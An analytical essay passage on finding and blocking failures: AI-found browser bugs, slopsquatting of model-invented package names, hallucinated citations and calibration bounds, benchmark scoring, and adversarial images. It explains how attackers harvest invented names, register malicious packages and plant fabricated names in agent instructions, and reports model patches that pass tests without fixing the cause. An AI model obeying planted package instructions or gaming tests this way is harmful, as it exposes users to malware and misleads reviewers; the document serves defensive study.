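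A simple model supports that guess and also shows that age is the better sign. Suppose programmers add 20 vulnerabilities a month and testers find 2% of the existing ones each month. The total settles at 1,000, because 2% of 1,000 is 20, and the average vulnerability survives for 50 months. Then a new tool lets the testers find half of the existing vulnerabilities each month. They fix about 500 in the first month and fewer in each month after that, until the total settles at about 40 and the average age at about two months. By then they are fixing 20 a month, as they were before they had the tool.

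In the long run, the number of fixes depends on how fast programmers add vulnerabilities, whether the stock is 40 or 1,000. Firefox's jump from about 20 fixes a month to 423 resembles the new tool's first month in this model. A later return to 20 would be consistent with Mozilla's hopes, but also with a tool that had run out of bugs it could find while others remained. The model leaves out that second possibility because it assumes that every bug is equally easy to find.

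Testers can use the age of bugs to tell a large stock from a small one, but only if they look at recent discoveries alone. Stenberg's graph shows the average and median age for the whole collection, which change slowly as new bugs are added. If a project had recorded 180 vulnerabilities with an average age of seven years, 20 brand-new ones would lower the average only to 6.3 years. Curl's flat curve is therefore compatible with some recent improvement. Like every other measure here, age doesn't account for bugs that no tool can find.

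V8 gives some idea of how fast new code can introduce bugs. In six months, Fuzzilli and BigSleep, both aimed at recent changes, found between 51 and 73 distinct vulnerabilities, depending on how much their findings overlap. That is roughly 9 to 12 a month in one component of a browser whose developers already had a mature testing system.

Repairs are new code and can have bugs of their own. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex vulnerabilities under a range of conditions. They counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the vulnerability without wrongly changing what the program did. Few repairs met this standard. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable paths, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying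 cause in place. Six difficult cases can't show how often repairs to ordinary bugs fail, and newer models may do better. But a check that blocks the known test case without fixing the cause is a blocklist entry, and is likely to displace the failure to other inputs.

Finding bugs has also become faster than fixing them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. He found that Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos to secure their software, had led to only 217 fixed vulnerabilities after seven months, out of thousands reported. That count can't include every Firefox 150 bug individually, because there were 271 of them. Mozilla grouped the bugs it found internally for that release under three public identifiers, so counting identifiers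 would greatly understate its work. Even so, attackers can still exploit reported bugs that haven't been fixed.

Mozilla planned to have its system scan each change as programmers submit it, which would catch some new bugs before they reach users, as well as finding bugs already in the code. Mozilla also acknowledges that if AI writes more of the code, programs may outgrow human comprehension, and bugs may become more complex at least as fast as the tools improve. Its argument from design would then no longer apply.

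Researchers had reported several ways to escape Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects take their behaviour. Mozilla froze these prototypes by default to deal with the whole class of bugs at once, instead of fixing each one separately. When its engineers later read the logs of the AI system's attempts to escape, they saw that it had tried this approach many times and failed.

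## Software package names that models invent

Programmers build much of their software from packages, bundles of ready-made code that they download from public registries. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a language model writes code, it sometimes names packages that do not exist. This is a real case of the library's problem with invented book titles, with the registry as the catalogue. Researchers have collected enough of these names to show roughly what a blocklist would achieve.

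### How a model invents a package

A model writes a package name by predicting what text is likely to come next, and it does not normally look the name up. Because package names follow conventions, the model can easily produce a plausible one. In an example from Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a user wanted a tool to draw a diagram of a database, and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended a package called @dbml/sql-to-dbml. That package does not exist, although the names of other npm packages do begin with @dbml/.

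Different models sometimes invent the same package name, and Churilov suggests two reasons. The first is that tutorials and forum posts often call a package something other than its official name. For instance, a Python program with the line "import cv2" needs the package opencv-python, so a model that tells the user to install cv2 has given the wrong name. The second is that models overextend naming conventions. The JavaScript framework Ember, for example, has modules with names like @ember/service, which look like separate packages but come only as part of Ember.

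Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) checked some simpler explanations in *We Have a Package for You!*. Of 76,489 invented Python names, only 133 had belonged to packages that PyPI no longer carried, so outdated training data explains very little. About 9% were names of real JavaScript packages, suggested for the wrong language. Only 13% were within two characters of a real Python package's name, so most were not misspellings.

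### How an attacker profits

An invented name usually does little harm, because the installer finds no such package and reports an error. It becomes dangerous when an attacker registers it. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. An attacker can ask popular models thousands of coding questions, note which packages in the answers do not exist, publish malicious code under some of those names, and wait for a model to suggest one to somebody who installs it. Churilov estimates that collecting invented names from five models for research cost about $1,160 in model fees.

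This attack is called slopsquatting, from "slop", a word for careless AI output, and typosquatting, the older trick of registering misspellings of popular packages. Andrew Nesbitt recalls in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) that Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation suggested the word in April 2025. They had been discussing registries' logs of failed attempts to install missing packages, which would be as useful to an attacker as to a defender.

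The security company Aikido reports that an invented npm package, react-codeshift, got into a set of instructions for coding agents, apparently because an AI wrote them and nobody tested them. Copies of the instructions had reached 237 code repositories by the time a researcher, Charlie Eriksen, noticed the name and registered it. The package then received a couple of downloads a day, which Aikido attributes to agents following the instructions.

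Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, tested the whole attack in a harmless form using skills, which are small bundles of instructions that an AI agent can download to learn a task. They published an innocent skill under a name that the agent Claude Code kept inventing, then asked it the question that had produced the name. Claude Code recommended the skill again and, when they told it to go ahead, found and installed the one they had published.

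### Measurements from 2024 and 2026

Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. About half of the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and the rest were coding tasks that a model wrote from descriptions of popular packages. The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445, or 19.7%, did not exist. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and open models invented 21.7%.

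The models invented 205,474 distinct package names, and each came up only about twice on average. Even that overstates the variety of situations in which a name appeared, because Spracklen and colleagues asked for a list of packages twice for each code sample, and both lists could include the same invented name. In the Python tests, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one model.

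A model often invents the same package name again when it gets the same question. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 questions that had produced an invented name and asked each one ten more times. The original name came back more than once in 58% of cases, including the 43% in which it came back every time. It never came back in 39%. Recurring names are useful to an attacker, who needs to know in advance what a model will write. A blocklist can also catch them, but only if somebody has already asked the questions that produce them.

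Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. In November, Churilov checked the names against the live registries and corrected the results. The 199,840 answers contained 2,282 distinct invented names, and each model invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages it mentioned. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, was no longer an outlier. But the lowest rate, 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5, was no better than the 3.59% that Spracklen and colleagues had measured for GPT-4 Turbo.

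The two studies used different methods, so they are only loosely comparable. Churilov took names only from the install commands and import statements in the answers, while most names in the earlier study came from asking the model what its code required. This may be one reason the newer study has far fewer distinct names.

The rate of invented names also depends heavily on the questions. In Churilov's data, tasks written by a model led to roughly twice the rate seen with Stack Overflow questions. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, found almost no invented names when six models worked on realistic tasks from a standard benchmark. Any estimate of a blocklist's coverage therefore holds only for a particular mix of questions.

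In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) point out that modules such as math and json come with Python and are not in PyPI, so a study that looks up every imported name there will count them as inventions. In their tests, this mistake raised the measured rate of invented names for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov found no built-in modules among the suspected inventions, but did find correct imports like the cv2 example, and removed between 144 and 207 such mentions for each model.

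### What a blocklist would cover

Churilov's counts for the five models add up to 6,363 invented mentions. All five models invented 104 of the names, and those names account for a large share of the mentions:

| Names invented by | Distinct names | Mentions | Share of mentions | Mentions per name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five models | 104 | 2,699 | 42% | 26 |
| One to four models | 2,178 | 3,664 | 58% | 1.7 |
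| Any model | 2,282 | 6,363 | 100% | 2.8 |

If a coding tool had blocked those 104 names, invented packages would have fallen from about 4.4% of all package mentions in the sample to about 2.5%. Blocking more names would help much less. Another 128 names were each invented by exactly four models, so each must have come up at least four times. Blocking those too would raise the share of invented mentions blocked to 50% or a little more. The remaining mentions are spread across 2,050 other names.

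The 42% is optimistic for new questions, because the same answers were used to compile the list and to score it. Five of the npm names on the list were mentioned only 25 times in total, so each model must have produced each of those names exactly once, quite possibly in answer to the same question. If nobody asks that question again, those entries may never block anything. The 88 PyPI names are more likely to recur, since they average 28 mentions each. A fairer test would compile the list from half the questions and score it on the other half.

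Repeating questions can raise such a score, because a system that gets the same question ten times will produce some of the same names again. Yuan and colleagues put 500 questions to seven systems, ten times each, and found that 50 names covered 96% of the skills that Claude Sonnet invented. For all seven systems together, 500 names covered 57%. When they used 15,000 different questions and 12 systems, they found 5,669 invented names, of which 93% came from only one system.

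Even a blocklist of all 2,282 package names would miss some future inventions. Good-Turing estimates how many from the number of singletons. Churilov's paper does not give that number, but its totals set limits on it. None of the 104 names or the 128 names can be a singleton. That leaves 2,050 names, which share at most 6,363 − 2,699 − (4 × 128) = 3,152 mentions. Call the number of singletons f₁. Every other name among the 2,050 came up at least twice, so:

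f₁ + 2 × (2,050 − f₁) ≤ 3,152, and therefore f₁ ≥ 948

The estimated missing mass is thus at least 948/6,363, or 15%, and at most 2,050/6,363, or 32%.

The missing mass for new questions is probably higher than the singletons suggest. The draws are not independent, because five models answered each question. A name that all five gave in answer to one question is not a singleton, yet a blocklist compiled without that question would not have contained it. A better estimate would count every mention of each name that came up in answer to only one question. The result cannot be lower than the figure for singletons, and it could exceed 32%.

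The totals also don't determine how quickly a longer list would help. Singletons make up between 42% and 90% of the distinct names. Under a power law, s could therefore be anywhere from about 2.4, where lists work well, down to 1.1, where they barely work.

### What the model does after a block

The coverage figures don't account for the possibility that a tool will block a name and then prompt the model to try again. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a coding agent that does this whenever a package looks invented. They ran it with Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a programmer's own computer, on 300 questions, about a third of which they designed to provoke invented names.

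The agent produced acceptable code on the first attempt for 186 questions (62%). Only 28 of the 114 retries succeeded (25%), whereas about 62% should have if failures occurred at random. The agent passed 85 of the remaining questions to a larger model from the same family, which solved 14. So the failures were concentrated on certain questions, much as in the library's example of displacement. The comparison is not exact, because the agent raised the model's temperature (the setting for randomness) before each retry and also retried when an answer contained no code.

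Yuan and colleagues saw the same thing on a smaller scale. When they varied one model's temperature, it gave four different names for the same skill, none of them the real one.

### Checking names against the registry

An alternative to a blocklist is to check every package name a model suggests against the registry. The registry then serves as an allowlist, with about 857,000 entries for PyPI and 4.2 million for npm. This check would also catch the 15% or more of invented names that a blocklist of all 2,282 names would miss.

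Less direct checks work much less well. Yuan and colleagues gave most of their systems a web search tool and told them to verify each skill before recommending it. The systems still invented many names, because searching for a phrase that describes a common task finds plenty of pages even if no published skill has that name. Asking a model whether a skill exists was no better. Seven models averaged 51% at telling their own inventions from real skills, where guessing scores 50%. Spracklen and colleagues had better results with packages. Three of their four models recognised their own inventions more than 75% of the time, though this is still far worse than a lookup.

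A lookup passes any name that an attacker has registered, so Spracklen and colleagues reject it as a solution. Their objection is stronger than it first appears, because the installer already stops every invented name that a lookup would stop. Nobody can install a package that does not exist, so at the moment of installation the only invented names that can do harm are those that pass the lookup. A lookup does save programmers from broken code, and it can keep a bad name out of files that people will use months later, when an attacker may have registered it.

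In a follow-up, Churilov found that people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or 1.1%, within about six months. One of the packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, including one that its publisher described as a reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, so nobody knows how many are attacks.

The follow-up also included an accidental test of whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. Churilov had sent the list of names common to all five models to PyPI's security team and to the security company Socket, and published it by mistake the next day. During the six months it stayed public, people registered one of the 104 names on it and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% in both cases. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to publish a blocklist, but the groups were small, and the study could reliably have detected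 only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%.

The 1.1% leaves out names that attackers registered before the model suggested them, because Churilov does not count a name as invented if the package already existed. A separate check found at least 23 suggested names that had previously hosted malware. Ten were on PyPI, which no longer has the packages, so a lookup would report them missing. The other 13 were on npm, which had replaced the malware with harmless placeholders, so a lookup would find them. The records do not show whether the attackers got the names from a model or were hoping for typing errors. People or their tools may keep requesting such a name long after the registry has removed the malware. According to DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack*, the npm package unused-imports was still receiving 233 downloads a week in February 2026, although npm had put it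 under a security hold.

Raj and Sahu report a much higher figure for small models. Their system flagged 179 package mentions as inventions, but 90 of these used names that already existed on PyPI. They conclude that the existing packages were squats or low-quality lookalikes.

Their data do not support such a strong conclusion. Of the 90 flags, 36 were for pil, and "import PIL" is the correct way to import the popular image package Pillow. Another 18 were for faiss, tabula, haystack, camelot and skimage, which are also the import names of real packages. If all 54 came from correct import statements, then 36 of the other 125 flags, or 29%, were for names that already existed. Raj and Sahu say they have not checked every one of these packages, and some may be legitimate.

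A tool has to check more than a package's name to catch an existing package that is malicious. Raj and Sahu trained a filter on ten features, but it relied mostly on two: how many maintainers the package has and whether its listing links to the code-hosting site GitHub. A one-line rule using those two features did just as well. Hillah and colleagues use signs such as a recent registration date and a missing author. In their tests, this flagged two existing packages, which they gave a probability of about 30% and did not judge to be malicious. Filters like these tend to flag legitimate new packages, and an attacker can easily add a GitHub link.

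A tool could instead consult an old copy of the registry, which no later registration can affect. Djire and colleagues mention a similar earlier proposal to check packages against "time-aware" registries. An old copy would exclude genuine packages registered after it was made, and it would still include any malicious ones registered before then. A company could also keep a short list of packages it has examined, which would be safer but exclude far more useful code.

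None of these checks makes the model invent fewer names. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) retrains the model to invent fewer, while *PackMonitor* (2026) restricts which names it can write.

### Names that nobody may register

Registries can also keep their own blocklists. PyPI has a list of prohibited names that nobody may register, and npm's placeholders have a similar effect. A model can still invent a prohibited name, but any attempt to install the package will fail, whatever model or tool the programmer uses. An agent may respond to the error by trying another invented name, but attackers can no longer use the prohibited one.

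PyPI's list of prohibited names already covers some of the names that models invent. When Churilov disclosed more than 100 invented names, PyPI's security team replied that 41 were open to registration. The list and PyPI's rule that certain variant spellings count as the same name ruled out the others. On npm, only the organisation that owns a prefix such as @ember/ can publish under it. This protects four of the 16 npm names that all five models invent and leaves 12 open.

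A list of prohibited names can be useful even if it is far from complete. Unlike the attacker in the earlier power-law example, slopsquatters cannot exploit a single gap in the list at will, because they usually have to wait until somebody's model produces the name they registered. In Churilov's sample, the names common to all five models came up 26 times each on average, and the others less than twice. If the common names were prohibited, an attacker would need about 15 average names to reach as many people as one common name did before. However, registration is free, and somebody who registered all 2,178 of the other names would still capture 58% of the mentions of invented names. That many registrations at once might at least attract the registry's attention.

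Attackers may also be able to influence what the model writes. In tests on small open models, Djire and colleagues put fabricated package names into the questions, and the share of invented packages rose by up to 45 percentage points. An attacker who can insert a name into a project's documentation, or into instructions that agents follow, does not have to wait for a model to invent one. Such names can spread widely even when nobody is trying to spread them, as react-codeshift did.

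Yuan and colleagues want registries to reserve invented names before attackers can register them. In a review, Al-Zofi found that registries vary in how extensively they reserve names and in their rules on deleting packages. The logs of failed requests that Nesbitt and Larson discussed would probably be a better source of names to reserve than any researcher's sample, since they record what people and agents try to install.

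A registry could also block many names with one rule, for example by refusing any new name that is very close to an existing one. Of the 104 names common to all five models, 54 are a single character away from a registered package. But Spracklen and colleagues found that 13% of invented names were within two characters of a real package, so a similar rule would probably stop few of the rarer inventions. It would also hinder honest programmers. Churilov notes that with about five million names already in use, being within two characters of one of them is weak evidence about a name.

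## Invented facts and references

Language models also invent facts, and most facts have no registry to check them against. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

### Facts without a pattern

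Some of these errors follow from the way models learn, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved this for arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Their example is a sentence about who ate a tuna sandwich, and where, when and why. By contrast, a model can learn the rules of arithmetic and apply them to new sums.

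The first step of the proof is to estimate how many arbitrary facts the training text leaves out. If we draw one more true statement from the same source, the chance that its fact is absent from the training text is a missing mass, this time of facts instead of failures. The Good-Turing estimate of that chance is therefore the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once. As with failures, a larger sample may reduce this missing mass only very slowly.

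The second step is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability make up, on average, that same fraction of real text. Pretraining, the first stage of training, pushes a model towards calibration because it rewards accurate prediction of text. If the model gave some group of statements too little probability, raising the probability of the whole group would improve its predictions.

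Real text keeps mentioning facts that aren't in the training text, so a calibrated model has to generate statements that aren't in its training text at about the same rate. But the model cannot distinguish which of these statements are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of those it generates are false.

There is one possible way out. Calibration only constrains averages over groups of statements that the model treats as equally likely, so a model could put familiar facts and unseen statements in the same group, and so shift some probability onto the familiar ones. Kalai and Vempala show that this makes little difference, because the familiar facts are too few to absorb much of it. With 99% probability, their bound is:

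rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, each containing at most one fact. The bound also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely, which is false when, for example, someone eats the same lunch every day.

No general argument of this kind can prove a much higher minimum rate of false statements. Kalai and Vempala describe an artificial model that usually repeats facts from its training text and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. The model is almost perfectly calibrated, and its rate of false statements is no higher than the share of facts that appear only once in the training text.

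The bound is more informative than the common remark that language models will always make some errors. Any model that gives every sentence some probability will eventually produce a false one, though perhaps very rarely. *Innovation* (2026) distinguishes the existence of errors from their rate, which for a calibrated model is roughly the missing mass.

### From writing to judging

The 2025 paper derives a similar bound by comparing writing with judging. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as accepted whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible falsehoods. If V is the number of valid statements, then:

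error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at that one threshold.

The proof covers the two mistakes a model can make when judging statements. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/E and will write it at least that often. If it rejects true statements, it has given low probabilities to statements that make up a real share of the text. A calibrated model must then write low-probability statements at about that rate. The true ones among them have a total probability of at most V/E, so the rest must be false. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half of the test.

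This version allows for questions and the answer "I don't know", and it also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. A later model, DeepSeek-R1, spells out the word and reliably counts one. Better reasoning can fix counting mistakes like this, but it can't recover a birthday that was missing from the model's training data.

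Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. Even if the model has learned those 20 million perfectly, they imply that about 20% of further questions drawn from the same distribution will be about people whose birthdays it has never seen. For those people, a calibrated model can do no better than spread its guesses over 365 dates, so it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Its overall error rate is then 19.95%.

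The judging test gives nearly the same answer. For an unseen person, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. It is therefore wrong about every true statement about an unseen person, and these statements make up 10% of the test. The floor is twice that share minus 2/364 (both the right date and "I don't know" are valid answers), or 19.45%. A general theorem in the same paper holds for any learning method and guarantees a floor of about 18% at 99% confidence, minus any miscalibration.

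The 2023 bound would be useless here because its third term, 300/364 or 82%, would be subtracted from only 20%. The bound works better for facts like what someone ate for lunch, which have many more false versions for each true one.

### Why a list of false statements falls behind

If users ask this model about a million people whose birthdays it has never seen, there are 364 million possible false answers, all about equally likely. A blocklist of a million entries, one wrong date for each person, would stop about 0.27% of the false answers.

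Letting the model try again after a blocked answer would hardly help, because it would usually give another wrong date. Even if the blocklist contained 300 of a person's 364 wrong dates, the model would still be wrong 98.5% of the time. The errors would stop only when the list contained all 364, and anyone who could compile that list would already know the right date and could put that single date in an allowlist instead.

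Real models probably guess some birthdays more often than others, just as a few of the package names they invent are common. But blocking a popular guess such as 1 January for everyone would also block it for people who were born that day. Each entry therefore has to specify both the person and the date, so it can't prevent errors about anyone else.

Invented references are even harder to list, because there is no fixed number of wrong titles a model can give. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong.

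### Invented cases and papers

In August 2025 a federal judge in Arizona sanctioned a lawyer over a brief in a Social Security appeal. The brief cited Brown v. Colvin, Wofford v. Berryhill and Hobbs v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration, each with a case number and a judge's initials. Cronkite News (2025) reports that the judges were real but the three cases were not. The court found 12 of the 19 cited cases "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported".

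A filter for suspicious names would have had little basis for flagging these. Social Security appeals normally name the head of the agency as the defendant, so a great many real cases have names just like them.

Kalai and Vempala's bound doesn't explain most invented references, as they point out. Authors list their papers on their websites, and several indexes usually list them too, so few references appear only once in a large training text. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store them all. This is a substantial gap, since invented references are probably the best-known hallucinations. The judging argument partly fills it, because it applies whenever a model can't tell real references from plausible ones, whatever the reason. It doesn't predict how often that happens. Still, there is no statistical reason why better models should keep inventing references when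 the real ones are well documented.

The number of recorded cases has kept rising so far. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about invented material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 decisions in December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year. By November 2026 the total was above 2,000, according to Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026).

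These figures are not strictly a discovery curve, because more lawyers now use AI and more judges know to look for invented cases. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, with a few exceptions. It does not try to count every fake citation, and one decision may cover a dozen.

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined every paper from three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers cited at least one work that doesn't exist, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers after a cautious manual check of 464 candidates. The number at the SIGCSE Technical Symposium rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

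The trend in biomedicine is similar. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in *The Lancet* that found invented references in one in 2,828 papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. The study found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, or about 1.4 per affected paper, which suggests that most authors check most of their references and miss one or two. None of these studies measures how often the same invented reference appears in different papers, which one would need to know to estimate a blocklist's coverage.

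Correcting the known errors may not be enough either. In *ai hallucinations* (June 2026), Masnick described lawyers who were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief with more fake cases. That looks like displacement, although the lawyers could have prevented it by looking up each case.

Looking up a citation is a stronger defence than looking up a package name, because a stranger can't add an opinion to a court's records under an invented name. Hicks describes free citation lookup tools from the Free Law Project. But a lookup shows only that a case exists. A brief can cite a real case that doesn't support its argument, and Hicks warns that AI can also produce arguments that subtly harm the client.

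Some legal research tools find documents first and have the model answer from them, which reduces invention but doesn't end it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. Newer tools may do better, but a model can still misread a document it has been given.

### Why models guess

A model can avoid the errors that the calibration bound predicts by declining to answer. Suppose the model in the birthday example says "I don't know" about every person whose birthday it has never seen, and answers correctly about everyone else. It makes no errors, but its miscalibration δ is 20%, because the real text would not contain "I don't know" as an answer. Subtracting this from the 20% in the bound leaves a minimum error rate of zero.

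Miscalibration can make a model more useful. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) reduced hallucination by deliberately miscalibrating models, concentrating probability on well-learned facts. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), their simulations also confirmed that more novelty in the training text causes more hallucination, as the theory predicts. The strength of the effect varied considerably between models, so it is safer to treat the theoretical bound as a minimum hallucination rate than as a prediction of the actual rate.

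Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. Further training, known as post-training, can teach a model to abstain, which would be a generator-level fix.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of the way developers score them. They found that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess can gain a point but cannot lose one. If the test asks 1,000 questions about birthdays absent from the training data, a model that guesses will get about 2.7 right on average, while a model that abstains will get none. The guessing model ranks higher despite giving about 997 wrong answers.

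They propose that each question should state a confidence target t, with one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If a model's answer has probability q of being right, its expected score is:

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when q is greater than t, so a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the target. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and the birthday guesser would score about −9,000.

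They want this rule in the main benchmarks because a separate hallucination test would have little influence if all the others still rewarded guessing. The reasoning about incentives seems right to me as far as it goes, but it is not an experiment.

 It doesn't show how much less models would guess if the scoring changed.

### What abstention costs

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark, AA-Omniscience, that does penalise wrong answers. Its original version had 6,000 questions on obscure points in fields such as law, health and software. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces one that asks in what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced a certain phrase. The instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

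Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It therefore measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have abstained. The rates in autumn 2026 differed enormously:

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
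| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The first figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the others come from the firm's October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. Evidently a leading model doesn't have to guess half the time. The effort setting also matters, since Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was only 4% at medium effort.

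A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much. A program that always printed "I don't know" would score 0%, and on an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The share of all answers that are wrong is the rate multiplied by the share of questions that the model failed to answer correctly.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports both accuracy and hallucination rates for some older models. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%, so it was wrong on about 22%. Haiku gave less than half as many wrong answers as GPT-5, but also less than half as many right ones. Leaving partial answers aside, 44% of GPT-5's answers and 42% of Haiku's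 were right, so Haiku's caution did not make the answers it gave more reliable than GPT-5's.

Abstaining loses few right answers when a model's guesses are almost always wrong, but more as the guesses improve. Suppose a model would guess right on one of 20 questions in one group and on ten of 20 in another. Abstaining on the first group avoids 19 wrong answers and loses one right one, while abstaining on the second avoids ten wrong answers and loses ten right ones. A developer who keeps lowering the hallucination rate through abstention will eventually have the model decline questions like those in the second group.

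A model can also improve in both respects at once. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, while its accuracy rose modestly.

Whether a cautious model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, so it must have got about 12% wrong, which implies a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Gemini 4 Argon scored no higher than 64 with a hallucination rate of 4%, so it can have answered at most about 66% correctly. On 100 questions, Fable gives at least 13 more right answers than Argon and roughly 8 to 11 more wrong ones.

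The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. But a lawyer who cites an invented case can expect far more trouble than one who has to look a case up. If the score subtracted nine points for each wrong answer, Fable's would fall to about −29, and Argon would score higher even if it answered only a tenth of the questions correctly. Fable might abstain more often if its instructions stated that penalty.

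## Adversarial inputs to image classifiers and Go programs

Some failures, unlike wrong answers about obscure facts, almost never show up in a large sample of a model's output, yet anyone who searches for them can find as many as they like. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make a system get it wrong. Researchers first studied such inputs in programs that recognise pictures, and later found something similar in programs that play the board game Go, where the problem has proved unusually hard to fix.

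### Pictures that fool a classifier

An image classifier assigns a picture to a category such as "panda" or "school bus". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a neural network classified correctly and used a computer to search for a very small change to each one that would make the network misclassify it. They found such a change for every picture they tried, and it was usually too faint for a person to notice. Many of the altered pictures also fooled other networks, including some trained on different pictures.

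The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. Their network was 57.7% confident that a photograph showed a panda. After an invisible change to the photograph, the network was 99.3% confident that it showed a gibbon.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial inputs mostly with arithmetic. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a value for red, green and blue. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every number by 0.007, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the total by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the total by about 0.03. Real networks are more complicated, but they argued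 that these networks behave enough like this for the same attack to work. This is also why a tester who adds random noise to pictures will find almost none of these failures.

### Regions instead of points

Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial images fill broad regions. When the researchers kept moving an image in a direction that caused errors, the network's answer stayed wrong over a wide, unbroken range. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suspected that adversarial images were scattered like the rational numbers, extremely rare but close to almost every image.

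If a classifier's scores vary continuously, every picture it misclassifies is surrounded by others it also misclassifies. Suppose the wrong category leads the right one by a margin m for some altered picture, and this margin can change by at most L per unit of distance. The classifier then also misclassifies every picture within a distance m/L of the altered one.

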